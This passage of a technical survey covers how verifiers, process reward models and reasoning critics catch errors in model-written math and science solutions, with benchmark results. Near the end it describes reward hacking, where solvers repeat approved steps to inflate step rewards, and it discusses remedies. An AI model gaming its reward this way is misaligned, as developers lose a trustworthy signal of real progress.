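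The percentages are for Qwen and Llama models from 2024 or earlier. Zheng and colleagues did not notice any model with a much higher rate than the others, so the difficulty of the problem seems to matter more than which model solves it. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the team discarded disputed chains, which were probably flawed more often than the rest.

Reasoning-trained models also reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each label went through three rounds of review. Across 146 problems with a definite answer, 80.1% of the answers were right but only 39.7% of the solutions were soundly reasoned.

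| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Soundly reasoned right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning (competition problems) | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but in the results table it is the share of correct answers with sound reasoning, which leaves 42.3% flawed. The zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad is based on 13 answers, but it is still believable, because a solver can often guess the answer to an olympiad question from small cases, and the harder part is showing that no other answer works. Guo and colleagues have a separate error category for solutions that rely on guessing.

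Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found that right answers with flawed deductions persist across models, datasets and ways of sampling, and that drawing more samples doesn't reduce them. These false positives distort pass@N most, because it counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gets the right answer, and each extra attempt is another chance to get it by luck.

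How much this matters depends on the kind of error. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning into types. In the mildest, the solver finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for |x|. In others, the solver assumes without proof that the extreme case is the symmetric one, or writes a few confusing lines and then gives the correct value without deriving it. A reader can easily fix the first error, but a "miracle step" leaves the answer without a supporting argument.

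Among physics solutions with a right answer and an error in the reasoning, serious errors may be the minority. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines 24 such solutions. Eight errors lay in an exploratory branch or were repaired by the solver, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the requested conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. Giving the monitor the reference answer did not help it find any of these kinds of error, as one would expect when the solution's answer is right. Guo and colleagues used a stricter standard, requiring every step to follow from what came before, so their 50% is not directly comparable with the 2 in 24.

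A right answer can also come from sound steps that avoid what the problem was meant to test, such as a numerical search in place of an analysis. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that a ProcessBench-style step checker flagged local slips in 53.0% of 117 right-answer science solutions that took no such shortcut. It passed 14.7% of the 109 that did take one. A checker that looks for false steps isn't built to detect a change of method, and it shouldn't treat one as an error unless the problem prescribes the method.

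### Training labels taken from final answers

Verifiers judge the answer and not the steps partly because of how developers train them. Cobbe and colleagues set the pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), which introduced GSM8K. They sampled many solutions to each problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. A program can produce these labels in any quantity without an expert reading the steps. But this method also labels a solution correct when it reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Some process reward models (PRMs) are trained on a related signal, the chance that a step leads to the right answer.

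*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) measured how often correct answers had valid reasoning on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, answered 59% correctly. GPT-4, given the relevant facts, judged that only 19% of those correct answers had valid reasoning. Its judgments agreed moderately well with the researchers' own on 100 samples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yes-or-no questions are close to the worst case for checking only the answer, because random guessing gets about half of them right.

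They then trained verifiers on three kinds of positive example. The worst set consisted of solutions with wrong answers, with the final answer replaced by the correct one. The standard set included any solution with a right answer, and the best set included only those whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved. In the test, each verifier chose among five candidates: one with a right answer and valid reasoning, two with a right answer and invalid reasoning, and two with both wrong. Choosing at random would pick the valid candidate 20% of the time and a candidate with a right answer 60% of the time.

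The verifier trained on the worst set picked the valid candidate about as often as chance, and the one trained on the best set did far better than the standard one. As the share of approved examples mixed into the standard set grew, the verifier got steadily better at choosing valid reasoning, while its rate of choosing right answers stayed about the same. A developer who tracked only the answers would have missed both the original fault and the improvement.

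Their remedy, REPS, needs neither GPT-4 nor human labels. The model that wrote the solutions compares pairs that reached the right answer and picks the better reasoned one in each pair by majority vote. The winners are compared in the same way until one solution is left, which becomes the positive example. Compared with standard verifier training, REPS raised the rate of picking valid reasoning from 38.9% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge (science questions), from 36.0% to 40.9% on DROP (reading comprehension), and from 30.1% to 39.0% on StrategyQA. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose by only 2.4 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 on DROP.

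The results are modest, since the improved verifiers still chose a badly reasoned solution about half the time or more, and repeated comparison seemed to strengthen the model's preference for longer reasoning. The models are also old. But the experiment changed only the positive examples, so it isolates their effect well.

### Tests that separate the answer from the steps

The direct test for the shortcut is to edit a chain so that its answer and steps no longer agree. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) applies this test to the judges behind CoT-Pass@k, a measure that credits a solver only if a judge model also approves its reasoning. It tests three judges on mathematics problems in several languages. The table gives the percentage of chains each judge accepted by majority vote. The truncation figures come from subtracting the reported drops.

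| Version of the chain | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| A wrong number in a middle step, right answer kept | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Reasoning truncated, right answer kept | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Steps untouched, final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |

Putting a wrong number in the middle of a chain did not change two judges' acceptance rates and slightly raised the third's. Changing only the last number lowered V4-Flash's acceptance rate by 75 points and Qwen3.6's by 64. The judges were right to reject those chains, since the final step no longer followed, but they rejected chains almost only when the answer was wrong. Under the rules of ProcessBench or Hard2Verify, the wrong number in the middle is also an error, and a verifier that doesn't report it will fail to locate the error, even though a judge might reasonably forgive it as a typo that the surrounding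 steps correct.

In a fifth version, the wrong value ran through the whole chain, so the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. More of the reasoning was wrong than when only the last number changed, yet the judges accepted it more often: acceptance rose from 18% to 25% for V4-Flash and from 34% to 54% for Qwen3.6. A judge that only compared answers would have rejected both versions equally often, so these judges also responded to whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer.

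Asking the judge to check the reasoning as well as the answer is probably not enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), which proposed the measure, already used a prompt that emphasized the reasoning, "not just the final answer", and asked the judge to look for errors even when the answer was right.

In *C2-Faith* (2026), o4-mini judged reasoning that contained an altered step. When it caught the change, its explanation used phrases such as "does not follow" or "contradicts prior context". When it missed the change, it wrote that the step "directly follows" or was "a valid next step". It missed changes more often in steps built from procedural words like "let", "cancel" and "substitute", and caught them more often in steps with fractions, roots and sums, where there was something to recompute.

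Pairs of reasoning chains with the same answer make an even cleaner test. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes one for questions about images. The judge must prefer an error-free solution to a copy with one planted error and the same right answer, so a judge that relies on comparing answers can only guess.

Guo and colleagues tried to make the judge read the steps by asking it, in a separate call for each one, whether that step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. This raised the F1 of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model, from 75.9 to 83.4. They use standard F1, with flawed solutions as the positive class. On the 146 problems with definite answers, a judge that rejected every solution would score 75.2, so the original judge may have been little better than that.

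### When the chain sways a judge of the answer

The opposite failure occurs when a judge is deciding whether an answer is right and the reasoning leads it to the wrong verdict. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. They used 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical, and the judges gave verdicts without writing out any reasoning of their own.

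The table covers Natural Questions, where the solver, Qwen3-8B, got only 23.2% of the answers right. It converts the published figures to shares of the right answers and of the wrong answers. In each cell, the first number is for the answer alone and the second is for the answer with its chain.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 → 95.7 | 50.3 → 14.3 | 67.4 → 55.0 |
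| GPT-4o | 88.8 → 82.8 | 69.5 → 71.4 | 79.2 → 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.4 → 75.0 | 54.9 → 76.6 | 73.2 → 75.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5 → 56.0 | 71.4 → 92.4 | 80.9 → 74.2 |

When shown the chain of reasoning, the small judge accepted nearly every answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 44% of the right ones. Tu and colleagues count Claude as a success because its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But three quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge can raise its accuracy by rejecting more of them. Balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, improved only for DeepSeek-V3.1.

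A strong solver can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, every judge accepted more answers after reading them. The team also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The answers had not changed, and 44.8% of them were right. Putting the same sentences at the end of the chain lowered GPT-4o's rate by only about 9 points. Judges that worked through the problems themselves might be less affected, but the experiment did not test this.

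### When comparing answers is enough

If the user wants only a correct final answer, most of the objections above matter much less. Tu and colleagues note that a judge meant to assess the answer is wrong to reject a correct one because its reasoning is flawed. Their results support withholding the chain from such a judge, at least when it can't work through the problem, since three of the four judges in the table had higher balanced accuracy when they saw the answer without the chain.

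A match is also strong evidence that an answer is right when wrong answers rarely coincide. Suppose a tenth of the solver's answers are right, the verifier solves 30% of the problems independently, and two wrong answers agree 2% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 30 right ones and about 13 wrong ones, so 70% of what it accepts is right, compared with 33% for the careful verifier at the same base rate. If popular wrong answers raise the agreement rate to 20%, the verifier accepts 126 wrong answers, and only 19% of what it accepts is right.

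Some users therefore ask the verifier to solve the problem itself before judging. Zhou and colleagues tested a solve-first prompt, which requires the verifier to write its own solution and final answer and refer to them when judging. Under both this prompt and their ordinary one, Qwen2.5-72B recognised right answers more easily on easy problems and had more trouble catching wrong answers from strong solvers. They ran this test to check that their findings did not depend on the prompt's wording, so it is not evidence that solving first makes a verifier more accurate.

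A verifier that has to solve the problem first also loses some of the advantage of checking, because it would use about as many tokens as the solver it replaces. In a separate comparison on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o used an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to check a solution by the small model Qwen3-4B. The two methods gave nearly the same accuracy, 95.2% and 95.4%, and the small model alone reached 93.8%.

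Another weakness of a solve-first prompt is that the verifier can still see the other solution while it works. It is safer to have the verifier solve the problem in a separate call that doesn't include the chain, and let a program compare the answers. Someone looking for the first error can use the result as a quick filter. A mismatch means that either the solver or the verifier made a mistake, and a second independent attempt will often show which. On hard problems, a match is little evidence that the steps are correct.

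## Models trained to score each step

A verifier trained on final answers learns to judge final answers, so many developers train on steps instead. To build a process reward model (PRM), they usually take an ordinary language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number at the end of each step. They then train it on chains with labelled steps until the number is near 1 after correct steps and near 0 after incorrect ones. The PRM reads a chain once and returns all its scores together, which takes far less compute than having a critic write out its reasons.

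To compare whole chains, users combine the step scores, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. Suppose one ten-step chain scores 0.95 on every step, while another scores 0.99 on nine steps and 0.65 on the sixth. The products are almost equal, 0.60 and 0.59, but the lowest scores are 0.95 and 0.65. If scores below 0.7 count as errors, the first chain passes and the second is marked as having its first error at step 6. The product also falls as a chain gets longer, even if every step is correct.

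### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to check and made progress towards the solution, neutral if it met all of these conditions except progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the right final answer but saw no worked solution, because the team did not want to steer them towards one route. In nearly all of the data, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

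For labeling, the team mostly chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each, so each label taught it more. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The finished PRM chose one of up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and its choice was right on 78.2% of them. A model trained only on final answers did slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM did much better than both. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choice among 100 attempts was right on 72.9% of questions, against 63.8% for the answer-trained model and 61.3% for the vote. These tests measure whether the chosen answer is right, not how well the PRM locates errors.

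### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a program that needs only the right final answer to each problem. It cuts a chain off after step *i* and has a model, the completer, finish the solution *N* times from there. If the finished solutions give the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the right answer is $a^*$, the step gets one of two labels:

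$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}$$

Suppose a model writes eight continuations after each step of the pencil problem, whose right answer is 92 euros. The counts in this example are invented. After step 1, which correctly finds 36 pens, seven of the eight continuations reach 92, so the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. After step 2, which claims that 2 × 10 = 30, six continuations keep the mistake and reach 102, while two correct it and reach 92. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is still 1, so the false step goes into the training data as correct.

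Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 hand-labelled grade-school math steps. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, 86% of the hard labels were right. More continuations made the hard labels worse, which they attributed to false positives. For example, if a continuation recovers from a false step 10% of the time, at least one of four will recover 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time.

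The method also makes the opposite mistake on hard problems. If the completer solves a problem only 5% of the time even from a sound start, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the program will label a sound step incorrect. Fewer continuations would make this worse. No choice of *N* fixes both mistakes, though a stronger completer makes the second less common.

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) takes a third approach, using formal tools such as the logic solver Z3 to label the steps.

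### Correct steps and promising steps

A human label records whether a step is right, while a sampled label estimates the chance of success from that point on. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that sampled labels turn PRMs into value models, which predict this chance.

The two scores differ most on steps that are correct but useless. Restating a hard problem, for example, introduces no error, but the chance of success may stay close to zero. Lightman and colleagues ran into such steps early on, when their labellers built solutions one step at a time and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things" but made no progress. *VersaPRM* (2025) gives correct but redundant steps a separate "OK" label, one grade below "GOOD".

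Older labelling rules combined the two ideas. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look for the first "significant error", a step whose reasoning is incorrect or that makes the correct solution unreachable unless the step is revised. Under the second condition, a correct step that leads to a dead end would count as an error.

A solver needs both kinds of information while it is still writing. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, therefore use both scores. *V* is the probability that a proposed step is correct, which comes from an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM. *Q* is the probability that the solution will reach the right answer after that step, and it comes from a copy of the same PRM retrained on the outcomes of ten continuations per training example. The program accepts a proposed step with probability

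$$w = V^{\alpha} \, Q^{\alpha},$$

where α sets how much to trust the verifiers. Suppose α = 1 and one proposal restates the problem, with *V* = 0.99 and *Q* = 0.2, while another tries a useful substitution, with *V* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0.6. A program that looked only at *V* would prefer the restatement. With both scores, it accepts the restatement 20% of the time and the substitution 54% of the time.

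If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it chooses one of them at random, favouring those with higher weights. This fallback happened at about 46% of steps even with α = 1, though Fadeeva and colleagues call it relatively infrequent. They report higher average accuracy than the baselines they tried, using small solvers of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Only *V* helps locate the first error in a finished chain, because a low *Q* may just mean that the problem is hard.

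### PRMs on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench and used it to test five open process reward models (PRMs), at least three of which were trained on sampled outcomes. They also trained their own PRM on PRM800K, after removing problems that appear in ProcessBench. The table gives balanced F1 for locating errors, with GPT-4o prompted as a critic for comparison.

| Verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
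|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 38.8 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 50.4 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.0 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |

On grade-school problems, Skywork-PRM-7B beat the PRM trained on human labels, although Zheng and colleagues had set its threshold to give the best possible score on those same problems. On Omni-MATH, it scored less than half as high as the PRM trained on human labels. Zheng and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to the sampled labels. These labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the continuations, so they may not carry over to other solvers' chains. They also treat any continuation with a right answer as a success, though on hard problems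 many right answers rest on faulty steps.

The five open PRMs also differ in size, base model and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the labels. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ProcessBench, ran a cleaner comparison by training PRMs on four sets of labels. They tested how well each PRM located errors in ProcessBench and how well it chose the best of eight solutions that a small model wrote for each problem in seven sets.

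| Source of step labels | Samples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | OlympiadBench, sound chains accepted | OlympiadBench, first errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 93.8 | 7.4 |
| Sampled, their own data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 41.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 97.1 | 24.7 |
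| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 87.3 | 35.7 |

Training on human labels gave the best error location, even though that set was the smallest and contained only MATH problems, while the hardest parts of ProcessBench use other problems. The second and third rows use the same problems and solutions, so the six-point gap between them comes from the labels alone. The PRM in the second row rejected most of the sound OlympiadBench chains, which would be expected if it had learned to predict failure on hard problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly all of them and missed nearly every error, so training on sampled labels can make a PRM either too strict or too lenient.

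In the best-of-eight column, the four PRMs' scores lie within two points of one another, and the PRM that was best at choosing solutions was far from the best at locating errors. A majority vote scored 66.2, higher than any of the four. Zhang and colleagues also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the final answer. This suggests that these models had gone back to judging the answer. A developer who chose a PRM by its best-of-eight score could easily end up with one that locates errors poorly.

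The remedy was to keep a sampled label only where Qwen2.5-72B, judging the steps, put the error in the same place. This discarded about 60% of the data. On ProcessBench, the PRM trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of Qwen's labels, and much better than one trained on the unfiltered sampled labels.

### The drop on Hard2Verify

The team also released two PRMs. The larger, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result for a PRM at the time. It scored 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues tested it on Hard2Verify. The five other PRMs they tested scored between 7.5 and 32.5. Two of these, the Skywork models, scored 7.5 and 8.4, about what a guesser would score by rejecting half the chains and picking steps at random.

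Pandit and colleagues offer several reasons. Their problems are harder, their solvers are much stronger, and most of their chains answer open-ended questions, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. They also argue that PRMs measure whether a step could lead to a correct, probably short, final answer, not whether the step itself is correct. This matters especially for proofs, which the sampling method can't label because they have no final answer to check.

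The published scores imply that the 72B model accepted about 90% of the correct steps and caught only 22% of the incorrect ones. False alarms on one correct step in ten add up over a whole chain, so the model accepted only 56% of the sound chains. It rejected 78% of the flawed chains but named the right step in just 28%, which means many of its rejections were for the wrong step.

Prompted models also do poorly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary chat model from the same family, scored 61.2 on ProcessBench but 16.4 on Hard2Verify, a steeper drop than the PRM's. So training on steps still helped, though much less than one would expect from the ProcessBench score.

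### Errors planted in sound solutions

Natural errors are expensive to label, and researchers who build a test from them have little control over which kinds it contains. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead uses planted errors. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular fault, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply. The 6,216 test cases fall into nine categories, eight of faults and one of alternative correct solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so up to one case in twelve may have a bad label.

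On the combined measure, people scored 83.8, Google's reasoning model Gemini-2-Thinking scored 68.8, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2. The PRM did much better on unsound steps (73.9) than on redundant ones (50.4). Since a redundant step can be true, the score on redundant steps is weak evidence of whether a PRM can find the first error. Nearly every model scored above 90 on the alternative correct solutions, including models that performed poorly everywhere else, because a lenient verifier easily does well in that category.

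Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. The statistics give this some support. PRMBench solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, while the flawed chains in Hard2Verify have about five wrong steps out of roughly nine. Labelling rules explain part of the difference, but a real mistake also tends to make later steps wrong, whereas a planted one may sit among steps that still agree with the original solution. That inconsistency could make it easier for a verifier to spot. The gaps between models also differ between the two tests, though the ranking is the same. Skywork-PRM-7B is only three points behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on PRMBench, but on Hard2Verify it scores 8.4 to the larger model's 37.3. The problems in Hard2Verify are much harder, though, so planted errors can't be the only cause. PRMBench is most useful for finding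 which kinds of error a given PRM misses.

### Scorers that write before they score

The PRMs described so far score each step in a single pass, so they cannot redo a calculation. Newer step scorers, such as ThinkPRM and GenPRM, write a critique of each step before scoring it. The term "generative PRM" can refer to either kind. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), for example, uses it for a model that predicts a single "no error" token after each step, with the probability of that token as the score.

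According to Pandit and colleagues, written critiques let the developer describe the criteria more precisely and let the user apply more computation to difficult chains. But they are slower, and the scorer may also need to be better at mathematics. He, Mu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* that a scorer that reasons before giving a verdict implicitly has to be able to solve the problem, which makes it unreliable on the hardest ones.

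Some verifiers from 2026 also use tools. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) splits the checking between two agents. The forward agent breaks the solution into small claims and checks whether each follows from the one before, running Python code when a claim involves calculation. The backward agent starts from the final answer and checks whether it meets every condition in the problem, which can reveal an omitted case that the forward agent didn't catch. The team then trained one 4-billion-parameter model to do both jobs, first on 15,000 example checks and then by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more solutions. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict on the whole solution and −1 for a wrong one.

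The trained verifier picked a correct solution from 128 candidates on 79.0% of 500 MATH problems. It scored 25.2 points higher than one of the reward models trained on answers and 8.8 points higher than a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Qwen team. The same base model with ordinary step-by-step thinking reached 72.4%, so the agents, tools and training together added 6.6 points. On GSM8K, the Qwen PRM did better, with 95.4% to the verifier's 93.3%. The verifier's training needs no step labels, but these tests don't measure how well it locates errors.

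### Training a solver on step scores

Wang and colleagues used their process reward model to train solvers by reinforcement learning, with a reward after every step. They compared this with training on rewards from a model that scores only the whole solution.

| Solver | Test | Before | Whole-solution reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
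| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did better every time, but the whole-solution reward alone produced about three fifths to two thirds of the gain. Later work cited by Pandit and colleagues also found that step rewards brought only limited improvement over whole-solution rewards. They report that interest in step rewards declined after DeepSeek-R1 showed how well simply checking the final answer works. The weaknesses they say DeepSeek-R1 exposed in PRMs include the difficulty of dividing text into steps, poor generalisation and reward hacking, in which the solver learns to raise its score without reasoning better.

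The simplest way to exploit a process reward model (PRM) is to repeat a correct step. In a common training method, the reward at any point in a solution is the sum of the rewards for all the steps from there on. If each approved step adds 0.1, a solver that restates a true fact ten times gains a full point without making progress. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes the broader problem to PRMs being learned models that predict whether a step is correct, whereas a program can check it.

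To stop the solver earning extra reward by repeating itself, He and colleagues merge neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought" and reward each thought once, so ten approved restatements earn no more than one. They also don't ask the scorer to solve the problem. If a solution reached the right answer, the scorer looks for a point where the solver notes its own mistake, finds the step that caused it, and judges the steps in between. If the answer is wrong, the scorer penalises only the parts of the working that the solver used in its final write-up. The step rewards stay small while the solver fails most attempts at a problem, to leave it free to explore.

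With 1,070 training problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition by 6.67 points, and a smaller solver gained 4.32 points from 700 problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 6.67-point gain is two problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that their step judgments are unstable because they prompted a general model to make them without training it for the task.

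A solver can also become too strong for its scorer without reward hacking. Before Mistral-7B was trained against the Math-Shepherd PRM, using the PRM to choose among its solutions to 500 MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the majority vote reached 42.3% and the PRM 41.1%. The final difference is small, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the PRM was too weak for the improved solver.

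## Reasoning-trained models as critics

In late 2024, a well-prompted chat model could locate errors better than nearly any PRM, and models trained to reason at length then outperformed both. Two of the first such models were OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released that November. When Zheng and colleagues prompted models to find the first error in each ProcessBench chain, GPT-4o averaged a balanced F1 of 61.9, QwQ 71.5 and o1-mini 87.9.

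| Critic | Runs per chain | GSM8K: sound accepted | GSM8K: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound accepted | Omni-MATH: errors located | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 91.2 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Majority of eight | 95.3 | 81.6 | 68.0 | 55.7 | 71.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One | 67.4 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 29.5 | 49.1 |
| o1-mini | One | 97.9 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 87.9 |

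The comparison between QwQ and GPT-4o is unfair because QwQ had eight runs and GPT-4o had one. In a single run that always took the most likely next word, QwQ averaged 49.1, behind both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B (58.5), an ordinary chat model. Voting added 22 points for QwQ and less than 3 for Qwen2.5-72B. In the single run, QwQ did badly on both sound and flawed chains, as would happen if it often got stuck in its own long reasoning without giving a usable answer.

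The o1-mini result is much stronger. On Omni-MATH, its rate of accepting sound chains was 26 points higher than GPT-4o's, and its rate of locating errors was 30 points higher. A stricter prompt usually raises one of these rates and lowers the other, so o1-mini was better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Its F1 there was 82.4, about six points below the rough human ceiling estimated from the annotators' votes.

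Longer reasoning lets a critic check an objection before committing to it and drop the objection if it is wrong. QwQ checked one on the cosine problem by trying an angle of 30°. Dropping wrong objections matters because each step in a chain is another chance for a false alarm, and sound Omni-MATH chains average 7.4 steps. If the steps are independent, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on these chains implies a false alarm on about 5.5% of sound steps, compared with about 1.2% for o1-mini.

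### Uneven gains in early 2025

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-mini and GPT-4o by scoring each critique on the correction it leads to. The critic reads a problem and another model's solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and gets credit if the corrected solution ends in the right answer. The paper uses this method because human evaluators who read critiques from CriticBench, an earlier test that scores only verdicts, judged 26% of them poor even though the verdict was right.

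RealCritic has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight datasets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions. About half of the solutions have the correct final answer, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues made both halves harder by taking wrong solutions from the strongest model that got the problem wrong and correct solutions from the weakest model that got it right. The reasoning in these correct solutions is often muddled.

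The only reasoning-trained model of the six, o1-mini, came first with an average of 65.6. Mistral Large, an open chat model, scored 61.0, and GPT-4o came last with 55.1. o1-mini's lead varied a great deal by subject. It scored 85.1 on MATH but only 44.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A score below 50 means it spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

Tang and colleagues tuned the prompt and added a check to discourage critics from solving the problem afresh. Four of the six models did better solving the problems unaided than after criticising someone else's solution. GPT-4o, for example, got 58.6% right alone and 55.1% after criticising. o1-mini improved from 59.3% to 65.6%, but its unaided scores look odd. It got 20.1% on a set of college mathematics problems where the other five models got 40 to 46%, and 68.1% on easy science questions where they got 87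 to 94%. If o1-mini had matched GPT-4o on those two sets, its unaided average would have been 65.0%, leaving almost no gain from criticising. RealCritic is therefore good evidence that o1-mini was better than the others at correcting solutions, but weak evidence that it was a better critic than its unaided scores would predict.

The DeltaBench results in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* support the opposite conclusion. The benchmark uses long reasoning chains from three reasoning-trained solvers: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Language models and test programs picked out chains that were probably wrong before any human read them. The critic must list every section that contains an error. Its score is ordinary F1 averaged over chains. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sections that are flawed) with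 recall (the share of flawed sections that are flagged).

| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.1 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | not given |
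| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 | not given |

GPT-4-turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the table, came first mainly because of its recall. F1 favors critics that flag a lot. If a fifth of the sections in every chain were flawed, a critic that flagged every section would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33, higher than GPT-4o and every reasoning-trained model in the table. The team had a similar problem with a PRM, whose F1 was 29.2 under one rule for turning scores into flags and 46.5 under another. They regarded the higher figure as an overestimate.

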